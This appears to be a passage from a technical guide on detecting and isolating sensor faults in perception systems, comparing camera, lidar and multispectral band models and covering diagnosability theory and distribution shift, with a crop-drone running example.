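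## Comparing the outputs of models that use different sensors

A residual can show that the five bands are no longer consistent with each other, but not that the perception model has misinterpreted correct readings. To detect that kind of error, a designer can give each sensor or group of bands its own model and compare the outputs. For the crop drone, the monitor would compare the two stress maps suggested earlier, one from a visible-light model and one from an infrared model, and count the plots that one model labels stressed and the other healthy.

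Most working examples come from road traffic, where a camera and a lidar observe the same street.

### Lining up two sets of results

The outputs must first be aligned in time and space. A spinning lidar sweeps across the scene while a camera takes the whole image almost at once, so the two record a moving car at different moments and in slightly different places. The driving-dataset paper *CATS-V2V* (2025) measured the effect by comparing each object's outline in the lidar data with its outline in the camera image, dividing the area where the two overlapped by their combined area. When the data were paired by nominal timestamps, the average score was 0.37, and only 39% of objects reached 0.5. Pairing by the moment the lidar beam hit each object raised the average to 0.46 and the share to 59%. A monitor that required a score of 0.5 would still have reported a mismatch for 41% of objects.

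The next step is to leave out whatever only one sensor can observe. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera and a lidar, each feeding its own model. A lidar generally has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera, so comparing their full object lists would produce frequent, unimportant mismatches. Their monitor therefore compares only the objects inside a zone around the car, which it recalculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions.

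The monitor then has to match the entries in the two lists. *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system for detecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, projects the lidar detections onto the camera image and matches them to the camera's detections by distance. This gives three lists: objects found by both sensors, by the camera alone and by the lidar alone. CLIFE keeps the unmatched objects so that it does not lose a pedestrian when one sensor drops out. An agreement check would use them as evidence that something may be wrong. If the maximum distance allowed for a match is too short, one pedestrian becomes two unconfirmed objects, and if it is too long, two neighbouring pedestrians can be mistaken for one confirmed object.

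Finally, the monitor compares the models' outputs for each matched object. Aslam and colleagues compare class, distance and size, with tolerances taken from a hazard analysis. In a parking-lot test, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no vehicle class. Once the poster was inside the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. The camera had recorded the poster correctly, so the error was in the camera model's classification. The test was a demonstration with a single scene, so it gives no rate of missed errors or needless stops. The design also requires a majority of models to confirm each object, which is impossible when there are only two models and they disagree.

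Each model gives each plot one label, so a crop map has no separate objects to match. The photographs must still be aligned, because each band has its own lens and its photograph is slightly offset from the others. A small registration error mixes leaf and soil along the edges of the rows, so comparing whole plots is safer than comparing pixels. The monitor should also skip plots that were not photographed in every band.

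### Model errors on sound data, and faults too small to change a label

Comparing outputs is most useful for finding objects that a model has missed, because these are hard to detect from one sensor alone. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor on the internal values of a lidar detector to recognise frames with a missed road user. Their best version scored 0.704, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it had to raise an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. A second sensor can give much more direct evidence of a miss, because the object may appear in one model's list and not in the other's.

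A learned model's output can also be checked against that of an algorithm that isn't learned. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a car's learned perception with a simple geometric algorithm that looks for obstacles in the lidar points. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters for safety, the geometric layer intervenes. An earlier version always intervened by stopping the car. The new one first sends the learned system the limits it has violated so that it can plan again, and takes over only if the new plan is also unsafe. The algorithm can confirm that an obstacle exists but can't identify it.

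A check that compares outputs cannot detect a fault until the fault changes a label. Suppose the drone's infrared model labels a plot stressed when the normalized difference red edge index, (near-infrared − red edge) / (near-infrared + red edge), is below 0.20, a cut-off invented for this example. The healthy canopy from the first table has an index of 0.29. If the near-infrared camera loses 10% of its sensitivity, the reading drops from 0.45 to 0.405 and the index to 0.24. The plot keeps its healthy label, and the two maps still agree. The label changes only when the loss reaches about 17%. A residual check would detect the fault earlier. With the residual spread of 0.031 from the mixed field, a 10% loss shifts each residual by about 1.5 spreads, and the CUSUM described earlier would raise an alarm after about six readings.

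Plots that were already near the cut-off would change their label sooner, so a small fault could slightly increase the number of disagreements. But models also disagree when nothing is broken. If two models mislabel shares e₁ and e₂ of the plots, and their errors are independent, the share on which they disagree is

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

If two models choose between the same two labels and each independently mislabels 10% of plots, they will disagree on 18% of plots, or 1,800 on a map of 10,000. If a fault doubles the infrared model's error rate to 20%, they will disagree on 26%. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and the monitor should test whether the disagreement rate is higher than on earlier flights without faults. At 10% each, both models will also be wrong on 1% of plots, and the check will miss these errors because the models agree. Real models often make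 the same errors, which raises that figure.

### How often sound sensors disagree

The largest count of such disagreements is for cameras and lidar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector separately on three public driving datasets, each recorded with a different set of sensors. For every annotated object, they noted whether both detectors, only one, or neither had found it. They counted an object as found if the detector's box, seen from above, overlapped the annotated box by more than 0.3. The records cover about 400,000 objects: 187,544 from nuScenes, about 191,000 from Waymo and about 19,000 from KITTI. Each record also lists properties such as the object's distance, direction, class and size, and the number of lidar points that fell on it.

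The table gives some of the nuScenes results, as percentages of the objects in each row.

| Objects | Lidar only | Camera only | Disagreement (total) | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.4 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| 0–10 m away | 13.5 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 70.9 |
| 10–30 m | 22.8 | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.7 | 46.2 |
| 30–50 m | 26.9 | 7.7 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 30.2 |
| Over 50 m | 18.8 | 3.8 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 19.1 |
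| Cars | 19.6 | 5.3 | 24.9 | 23.0 | 52.1 |
| Trucks | 24.2 | 2.9 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 46.5 |
| Pedestrians | 20.8 | 13.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 28.4 |
| Traffic cones | 14.3 | 16.8 | 31.1 | 38.7 | 30.2 |

The detectors disagreed on 31% of all objects, although the researchers had not inserted any sensor faults. A monitor that treated every disagreement as a fault would therefore raise alarms almost constantly. A low disagreement rate does not by itself show that the detectors are working well. Beyond 50 metres, they disagreed less often than at medium range, but mainly because both missed most of the objects. Overall, the lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector found 22% of those that the lidar detector missed. Comparing their outputs would have exposed only these misses.

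Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on the records to predict which sensor succeeds, then measured how much each property contributed at each distance. Within 10 metres, the number of lidar points mattered most. From 10 to 30 metres it was the object's class, from 30 to 50 metres its size, and beyond 50 metres the distance itself. The camera does better on small objects because they return few lidar points, while a distant truck is large enough to return some. Compared with the camera, the lidar did better on objects behind the car than on objects in front, probably because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider lens. Occlusion had a smaller effect.

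A monitor can use these patterns to judge how surprising a disagreement is. When a car was less than 30 metres away and had at least 50 lidar points on it, both detectors found it in 89% of cases, so a miss by one detector deserves attention. A cone with fewer than five points is often missing from the lidar list, so its absence is only weak evidence of a lidar fault. Testing a band against its conditional distribution follows the same principle.

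The figures depend on the detectors as well as the sensors. With an older camera detector, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4% instead of 13.7%. This share was higher for pedestrians than for cars with every detector tried and in all three datasets, but the breakdown by distance comes only from nuScenes. The records cover missed objects, but not false detections, weather or light. Building them also requires annotations, because a car in traffic can list matched and unmatched objects but not those that both detectors missed.

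Detectors that use different crop bands can differ just as widely for legitimate reasons. Scutelnic, Daffara and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-model ensembles for object detection in multispectral images*, trained separate detectors on colour images and on five single bands of greenhouse tomato plants, to find damage from a leaf-mining insect and from powdery mildew. Accuracy, measured as mean average precision (a summary of precision and recall), was 40% for the band at 630 nanometres but 4% and 2% for the near-infrared bands at 850 and 980. Both problems mainly change the leaf's visible colour, which near-infrared hardly registers. The 630-nanometre detector found 62% of the mildew cases and the 850-nanometre detector found 6%, so a rule requiring both to agree would have rejected at least nine in ten of the correct mildew detections at 630.

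The team then merged the detectors' results. Where boxes overlapped, the software kept the highest-scoring one, and it also kept boxes that only one detector had produced. The merged versions reached 31% to 39%, compared with 47% to 51% for single models that took the colour image and some or all of the bands together, and 52% for the best colour-only model. False detections accumulated, and with all the bands included, only 12% of the reported insect damage matched an annotation. Scutelnic and colleagues suspect that some of the rest was early disease that the annotators had overlooked, but they did not confirm this.

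Their study measures only accuracy, although the same outputs could also show how often the detectors disagreed and whether disagreement predicted an error. A crop team that compared detectors this way should not pair a model that uses the NDVI with one that uses the near-infrared band, because vegetation indices are not independent sensor observations, as *Multi-source UAV remote sensing for cotton Verticillium wilt resistance grading using TPAC-Net* notes.

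### When one model takes all the channels

The combined tomato models scored better, which helps explain why developers often feed all channels into one model. Such a model gives only one answer, with nothing to compare it against, so a conflict between the channels may go undetected.

A faulty band is most likely to go unnoticed in a model's output when its readings are plausible. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested how a model that identifies crops in satellite images copes with damaged bands. The model partly compensated when a band's readings were replaced with plausible values, such as the band's average, but not when the values were out of range. Compensation is good for the map, but it also means that a band can stop carrying information while the output still looks normal.

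When the model cannot compensate, its answers get worse without showing which channel is responsible. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that systems that merge camera and lidar data into one overhead view perform substantially worse when either sensor's data are missing, corrupted or noisy. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that a model given data from a corrupted sensor can do worse than one that uses a single working sensor. Leading methods in that paper lost 5 to 16 percentage points on a task that combines labelling the scene with separating its objects. The paper's own method, which estimates how reliable the camera data are and reduces their weight accordingly, lost only 1.2 points under sensor failure.

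Such weights can point to the wrong sensor when used as a fault signal. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) compared two ways of weighting images and sound when one of them was corrupted. One method often marked the image as corrupted when the corruption was in the sound. The other, which took more context into account, identified the corrupted source more reliably. A developer would need to test such weights with known faults in every channel before relying on them.

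A compromise is to keep the combined model but add a small classifier for each sensor. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, did this for models that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of the motion between frames. They found that the combined answer sometimes had lower confidence than one of the single-sensor answers, and that this was much more common when the combined answer was wrong. They attribute this to conflicting signals, which increase the model's uncertainty.

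They used this in training in two ways. First, they added a penalty whenever the combined confidence fell below that of either single-sensor classifier. Second, they swapped features, which are the numbers the model converts each input into before it reaches an answer. They exchanged a segment of 32 to 256 numbers between the video and motion lists, so that the features no longer matched. They then split the training label between the true action and an extra "outlier" class, in proportion to the segment's length. With 128 numbers exchanged, each class got half. This trained the model to give lower confidence when its inputs conflict. In use, the model ignores the extra class, and the monitor rejects answers with low confidence.

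On HMDB51, a standard set of action videos, the threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 52.1% of the errors before this training and 42.0% after it. The figure fell only from 55.5% to 52.5% on street scenes recorded by camera and lidar. Swapping contributed only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the swapped segments with random noise, the threshold accepted 42.9% of the errors on HMDB51, almost as good a result. They also corrupted only the video, with effects such as blur and frost, which is closer to a camera failing, and their method remained ahead in most cases.

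### A tolerance with a probabilistic guarantee

None of these comparisons shows how far a user can trust two outputs that agree. *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question in a simulated factory where five workers move among five robots. A radio system locates the tag that each worker wears, and a camera model independently locates the same workers. The monitor treats the two streams as consistent if the positions stay within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second. Requiring agreement over a period makes it less likely that two wrong positions pass because they briefly coincide.

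When the streams are inconsistent, the controller takes the last position on which they agreed and, without determining which stream is right, stops any robot that the worker could have reached since then by moving as fast as a person can.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses the errors on past cases to set a limit for the next one, without assuming a particular distribution. The developer gives each of k calibration cases a score, with higher scores for worse results, and sorts them from lowest to highest. For an acceptable failure probability α, the limit is the score at position

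⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next case's score will be at or below this limit with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 1,000 cases and α = 5%, the limit is the 951st score.

Balakrishnan and colleagues scored each of 1,000 simulated runs against the requirement that, if the streams are consistent, the reported position must have been within 0.8 metres of the true one throughout the last half second. A negative score means the run met the requirement with some margin. The upper limit on the score was −0.098, so a new run should meet the requirement with probability at least 95%.

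This holds only if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A sensor that begins to fail after calibration breaks this assumption, and an agreement check is meant to detect such failures. The simulation modelled the radio system's errors as random noise of the size given in product specifications, so the 95% figure does not cover a broken tag.

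The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over all runs, so it could hold overall but fail in one dark corner of the factory. A run in which the streams disagree also meets the requirement automatically. If the streams were consistent in only 20% of runs, a quarter of those consistent runs could be misleading without exceeding the 5% allowance.

One remedy is to measure how bad the conditions are and adjust the limit to them. *SCORE* (2026), a method for flying in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, adjusts the distance that an aircraft keeps from obstacles in this way. It also points out that if a sensor cannot detect part of the scene, no finite margin makes its readings safe there, and another sensor has to cover that part.

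A crop team could use the same method to set a limit on the share of plots where the two stress maps may disagree. The team would count whole flights as cases, since plots from one flight share the same light and camera condition. By the formula, it would need at least 19 sound flights at α = 5% and 99 at 1%. These calibration flights would have to be exchangeable with the next flight, which is doubtful if they took place in spring and the next one is just before harvest.

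## Finding which channel is wrong

The controller in the simulated factory could stop a robot without determining which position stream was right, but a crop team usually needs to know which band is wrong. The team can then have that camera repaired and perhaps still use the other four bands. If the team can't identify the faulty band, all the data from the flight is in doubt.

### Two channels and three channels

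Like the navigator's two chronometers, two altimeters, A and B, can disagree without showing which one is wrong. If A shows 112 metres and B shows 100, A could be reading 12 metres too high or B 12 metres too low.

Two correlated bands are little better. If their correlation ρ is 0.95, an error of one spread in x₁ shifts the residual of x₁ by 3.2 times its normal spread and the residual of x₂ by 3.0 times. The faulty channel has the larger shift, but the difference is so small that ordinary noise can easily reverse it.

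A third channel, C, adds two comparisons. Suppose that a comparison always fails when exactly one of its two channels is wrong. If A–B and A–C fail and B–C passes, either B and C are both right and A is wrong, or B and C have about the same error and A may be right. Majority voting assumes that at most one channel is wrong, so it identifies A as the wrong one.

That assumption is often reasonable. If each channel fails on 1% of flights, independently of the others, then A alone fails on 0.98% of flights. B and C both fail while A works on only 0.0099%, and their errors would also have to match. The single fault is therefore at least 99 times as likely. But if B and C share a component that fails on 0.5% of flights and shifts both readings equally, the ratio falls to about two to one.

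Tolerances can also leave a vote undecided. If three altimeters with a tolerance of 9 metres show 100, 106 and 112 metres, only the comparison between 100 and 112 fails, so there is no majority against either. A designer who only needs a usable altitude can take the median, 106. If only one sensor is faulty, the median is always within the range of the two sound readings.

### Why one bad band disturbs the others

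Each band has to be compared with a value predicted from other bands, because the bands measure different quantities and a direct majority vote among their readings is not possible. A faulty band also distorts the predictions made from it.

Suppose a field varies only in how much of the soil the canopy covers. The table gives invented reflectances for bare soil and full canopy, then the readings for a fully covered plot when the green camera reads 0.03 too high. The check predicts a band's reflectance by converting the readings from the other two bands into estimates of canopy cover, averaging them, and converting the average back into reflectance.

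| Band | Bare soil | Full canopy | Reading | Cover implied | Predicted from the other two | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.0800 | +0.0300 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.0875 | −0.0375 |
| Near-infrared | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% | 0.4125 | +0.0375 |

The error appears in all three residuals, and the smallest residual belongs to the faulty band. A rule that attributes the fault to the largest residual would pick red or near-infrared. A larger fault would not change the order of the residuals, because doubling the error doubles all three.

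Engineers call this effect smearing. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) notes that it affects any identification method based on residuals. The paper reduces smearing by adding a penalty to the training of the neural network that predicts the sensor readings.

### Leaving out each channel in turn

Leaving out each channel in turn and checking whether the rest agree can identify the faulty one. Without green, the red and near-infrared readings both imply 100% cover. If red or near-infrared is left out instead, green implies 50% and the other remaining channel implies 100%. Only leaving out green removes the conflict, so green is the faulty channel, provided that no more than one channel is wrong.

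Leaving out one channel at a time works only if the remaining channels can still disagree. If soil moisture varied as well as canopy cover, some combination of cover and moisture would fit any two of these bands, so leaving out any one band would seem to restore consistency. In general, if a scene varies in m independent ways, detecting a fault takes at least m + 1 channels, and identifying the faulty channel takes at least m + 2. With five bands, the check can therefore identify a faulty one only if the field normally varies in at most three independent ways.

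When the relations are linear, leaving out channel j reduces the squared Mahalanobis distance D² by exactly (r_j/σ_j)², as the earlier formula for two channels illustrates. The best channel to leave out is therefore the one whose residual is largest relative to its normal spread, σ_j. The green example was wrong because residuals were compared in raw reflectance, without dividing each by its σ_j.

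If one channel i has an error e much larger than the normal variation, this rule always picks the right channel. Let P be the inverse of the covariance matrix S. The error shifts the residual of channel j, in units of σ_j, by

e P_ji / √P_jj

For channel i itself this equals e√P_ii. No other channel can have a larger shift, because |P_ji| is never greater than √(P_ii P_jj).

Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, compared the two rules on real flight data from a Tecnam P92, a small aircraft, with 18 sensors. One rule chose the sensor with the largest raw residual. The other, reconstruction, calculated the correction to each sensor that would best restore consistency, and chose the sensor whose correction worked best. They fitted a principal component model to five flights and tested it on four others.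 In the test flights they added a constant error to the airspeed reading, assumed that the software had already detected a fault, and counted how often each rule picked airspeed as the faulty sensor.

| Airspeed error | Largest residual | Reconstruction | Reconstruction using the past second of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 29.7% | 21.8% | 42.5% |
| 2 m/s | 29.4% | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| 3 m/s | 34.4% | 89.9% | 97.1% |

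Tripling the error barely improved the largest-residual rule, as the green example suggests. Reconstruction improved quickly, but at 1 m/s it did worse than the simpler rule. Its guarantee assumes that the fault is much larger than the model's errors, and at 1 m/s the two are similar in size.

A variant measured how unusual the readings were along the retained components, instead of the error left after reconstruction. Using the past second of data, it identified the faulty sensor 87%, 99.1% and 99.9% of the time at the three error sizes. This is probably because the basic model retained 14 of 18 components, so much of the fault lay along them. But an unusual manoeuvre also produces unusual readings along those components, and because the test assumed perfect detection, it could not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

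Cartocci and colleagues also accumulated evidence over time. Ten times a second, the software added 0.01 points to the sensor it picked as faulty and subtracted 0.005 from every other sensor. It declared a fault when a sensor reached 0.2 points, which took at least two seconds. On average, a sensor gains points only if the software picks it more than a third of the time, which filters out brief mistakes. For an error of 0.75 m/s, accumulating evidence raised the share of correct identifications from about 67% to about 94%. All these results are for constant errors in one sensor, and a slow drift would be harder to identify.

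*Dependable Structural Health Monitoring Using Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) uses a Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a structure by weighting each sensor according to its assumed noise. To leave out one sensor at a time without removing it from the calculation, the software sets that sensor's assumed noise very high, so it has almost no influence on the estimate. The filter can then reconstruct what a faulty sensor should have read.

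If several sensors may be faulty, the number of possible fault combinations grows quickly. Eighteen sensors form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. The method in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* avoids testing every combination, and its workload grows only in proportion to the number of sensors. It identified 83% of single faults. With multiple faults, the overlap between the flagged sensors and the faulty ones averaged 83%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either.

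### Fault signatures

A fault's signature is the pattern of failed tests it produces. A designer can list the signatures in advance and compare each new pattern with the list. The table lists the signatures for a crop camera with four tests, each comparing two neighbouring bands. The signatures shown apply if a test fails whenever exactly one of its bands is wrong.

| Faulty band | Blue–green | Green–red | Red–red edge | Red edge–near-infrared |
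|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Green | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Red | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Red edge | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Near-infrared | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Every row is different, so four tests are enough to identify any single faulty band. But one missed failure can point to the wrong band. If green is faulty and the green–red test happens to pass, the pattern matches a fault in blue. A fifth test, between blue and near-infrared, would close the chain into a ring, and a fault in any one band would then cause two failures. If one of those were missed, the pattern would match no single fault, which is safer than matching the wrong one.

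Another way to separate faults is to add a residual that does not depend on one of the possible sources. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a study of a turbocharged engine, illustrates this with a system that has one input and two sensors. Residual r₁ responds to a fault in sensor 1 or the input, and r₂ to a fault in sensor 2 or the input. If only r₁ crosses its threshold, the fault may be in sensor 1, or it may be in the input but too small to trigger r₂. The additional residual, r₃, predicts sensor 2 from sensor 1 without using the input. The fault is in sensor 1 if r₁ and r₃ cross their thresholds, and in the input if r₁ and r₂ do but r₃ does not.

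The drone's light sensor is a shared input of this kind. A uniform scaling error leaves the ratios between bands unchanged, so a residual calculated only from those ratios could serve as r₃.

### How many faults the tests can identify

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) sets out a general theory of fault identification for self-driving cars. It starts from a list of failure modes, the specific ways each part of the system can go wrong. Each diagnostic test returns pass or fail for a group of failure modes, called its scope. The results of all the tests together are called the syndrome. A diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes in its scope and can also include prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

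How much we can learn from a syndrome depends on how reliable the tests are. The theory has three models of test reliability, based on how many of the failure modes in a test's scope are active.

| Model | None active | Some active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

Weak-OR fits a comparison of two classifiers that may make the same mistake. The earlier vote among A, B and C is also based on this model.

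A graph is k-diagnosable if the syndrome identifies all the active failure modes whenever there are no more than k of them. For Weak-OR tests that each compare two failure modes, out of N in total, three conditions together guarantee this:

- k is at most (N − 1)/2.
- k is at most the number of tests that cover the least-tested failure mode.
- For every whole number q from 0 to k − 1, any group of N − 2k + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

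The limit of (N − 1)/2 means that the sound channels must outnumber the faulty ones. It gives k = 0 for two channels, 1 for three and 2 for five. The other conditions require enough well-placed tests to use that majority. In the chain of four band tests, blue and near-infrared each appear in only one test, so k is 1. Adding a fifth test between those two bands closes the chain into a ring and raises k to 2. Testing all ten pairs of bands would not raise k further, although the extra tests could compensate for unreliable ones.

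The theory comes from research on multiprocessor computers. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) traces it to Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967) and Hakimi and Amin (1974). One of the paper's examples has five processors in a ring, each of which tests only the next. This ring can identify one fault but not always two. If processors 1 and 2 are both faulty, the only test of processor 2 is unreliable because processor 1 performs it. If processor 2 also passes processor 3, the test results are the same as if only processor 1 were faulty. A ring of bands can identify two faults because each comparison tests both of its bands.

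An error in one band may be small enough to stay within the tolerance, so the test passes when a Weak-OR test would have to fail. The test is therefore Weaker-OR, and k drops to zero because any fault could leave every test passing. A crop check can still identify many faults, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Probabilities describe such tests better. In the Noisy-OR model, failure mode i has a detection probability d_i when it is active and a false-alarm probability a_i when it is not. The probability of a pass is the product of (1 − d_i) for every active failure mode in the test's scope and (1 − a_i) for every inactive one. If a test covers two failure modes with d = 0.9 and a = 0.02, it passes 96% of the time when neither is active, 9.8% when one is and 1% when both are. Under this formula, a pass is least likely when both channels are wrong, which is unrealistic for two detectors that tend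 to miss the same objects.

### A trial on a simulated car

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone tried several methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The car had a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own obstacle detector, and a fusion module combined the three lists of obstacles into a fourth. For each pair of lists, the team checked whether the number of obstacles was the same, whether matched obstacles were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matched obstacles had the same class. With three checks on each of six pairs, there were 18 tests, which ran every 0.3 seconds.

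Ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, provided 1,650 samples. The team used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. The task was to identify which of 16 failure modes were active in each sample. Twelve were output faults, three for each of the four lists: missing or false obstacles, wrong positions, and wrong classes. The other four were faults in the modules that produced the lists.

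The simplest method marked every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. A second used a fixed reliability ranking (radar, then fusion, lidar and camera) and attributed each failed test to the lower-ranked source. A third looked for the smallest set of failures that could explain all the failed tests. The best overall was a factor graph, which combines test results with probabilities learned from the training samples to find the most likely set of failures. The best of four kinds of graph neural network reached 92.8%.

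| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Fixed ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |

Most of the improvement over marking everything came from knowing which sensor was usually less reliable. The factor graph beat the fixed ranking by 24 of 2,640 decisions overall, while the ranking beat the factor graph by 17 of 660 on modules. The decisions are not independent, because many samples come from the same drives. The journal version of the study (2023) says the random split may leave training and test samples only 0.3 seconds apart, so they can be almost identical. Neither lead is strong evidence that one method would do better on new roads.

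The ranking also has a weakness that does not show in its average. It attributes every disagreement between camera and lidar to the camera, and it can never identify a radar fault. That may work when most failures are obstacles that a camera model has missed, but it fails when a normally reliable sensor breaks. A crop drone's five band cameras are much alike, so there may be no good reason to rank one above another.

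Accuracy is a lenient measure here because it counts every inactive failure mode that a method correctly left unmarked. The factor graph's precision was 85% and its recall 67%, so it missed about a third of the active failures. In the training data, 51% of samples contained a failure. That share should be much lower in normal driving, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

The simpler methods were better at detecting whether anything had failed. The two baselines and the smallest-set method were right in 89.1% of cases, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph, which sometimes attributes a failed test to a false alarm. A monitor could therefore raise the alarm as soon as any test fails and use the factor graph only to find the cause.

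This system's graph is 5-diagnosable with OR tests, 3-diagnosable with Weak-OR tests and 0-diagnosable with Weaker-OR tests. These numbers refer to active failure modes, not sensors. Each faulty source involves at least two failure modes, because a wrong output also makes its module count as failed. Two faulty sources therefore involve at least four, so the formal guarantee with Weak-OR tests covers only one faulty source at a time.

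In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly identified the camera's error. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. For a few metres, the deer was outside the radar's field of view and the camera and lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision.

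### Later methods and faults that spread

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) uses the identified fault to work out what the car may have missed. If the radar detects an obstacle missing from the fused list, and the monitor finds that the radar is right, the software builds an alternative scene that includes the obstacle. It then estimates how much more dangerous the car's planned path would be in that scene. The method assumes that at least one module has produced the correct result.

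In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) replace fixed signatures with software that predicts, for the current situation, how a set of reliability tests would turn out under each possible fault. The software then multiplies the current probability of each fault by the likelihood of the actual results under that fault, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a damaged lens and one other fault start out at 50% each, and the results are three times as likely under the damaged lens, the probability of a damaged lens rises to 75%.

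The software can also move the vehicle to make the faults easier to distinguish. Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft photographing an asteroid, with three possible faults: a damaged lens, too few visible features and a rapidly moving scene. Every method identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that deliberately adjusted the spacecraft's orientation identified all three when they were mild. That method assumes one fault at a time and needs a model of each fault. A drone crew could gather extra evidence too, for example by photographing the calibration panel again after an alarm, because a change in one camera's sensitivity would appear only in that band.

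Knowing the kind of fault helps in choosing the test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends comparing sensors with each other for calibration faults, monitoring each sensor's health indicators for hardware damage, and checking timestamps and frame order for software faults. It reports that public data with labelled sensor faults is scarce, except for faults caused by bad weather. To help fill this gap, it provides 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar data and record each fault's cause, severity and affected part.

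A fault can also trigger alarms in components that are working properly but receive bad data. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) handles this on automated shuttles with a graph of which components depend on which. When localisation fails, the software immediately sets the status of perception, which depends on it, to "ignore" instead of reporting a second fault. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests each suspected module against the recorded data and selects the one whose failure best explains what went wrong, rather than the first one that behaves abnormally. On a crop drone, the NDVI layer and the stress map may both depend on the near-infrared band. If the check identifies that band as faulty, it should mark both products as unreliable but report only one fault.

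## Telling a faulty sensor from a changed scene

The methods for identifying a faulty band assume that a sensor is at fault. If the near-infrared residual turns strongly negative over the low end of a field, the near-infrared camera may be losing sensitivity, or that area may be under water. A crew that guesses wrong will either send a working camera for repair or trust a faulty one.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

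During training, a model learns p(y|x), the probability that a label y, such as "stressed" or "healthy", is correct given the readings x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three ways the data a model receives in use can differ from its training data.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on densely planted fields may be used on a thinly planted one. Readings that include a lot of soil become more common, but any set of readings that indicated stress before still does.

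In a label shift, p(y) changes, but plots with a given label look the same as before, so p(x|y) does not change. *Learning crop type mapping from regional label proportions* (2022) describes the Brazilian municipality of Campo Verde, where soybean was the main crop from October 2015 to February 2016, before cotton and maize replaced it. A model that had learned to expect soybean would report too much of it in April. The change in crops is a pure label shift only if each crop keeps its appearance, which is at best roughly true as plants grow.

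In a concept shift, the readings are distributed as before but their correct labels change. This happens if an agronomist decides that mild blight no longer counts as stress because treating it does not pay. It can also happen when the drone is used in another country. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* notes that more than sixty regional crop maps exist, with largely incompatible class definitions, so identical fields can have different correct labels in different countries.

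### A fault is also a shift, but it needs a different response

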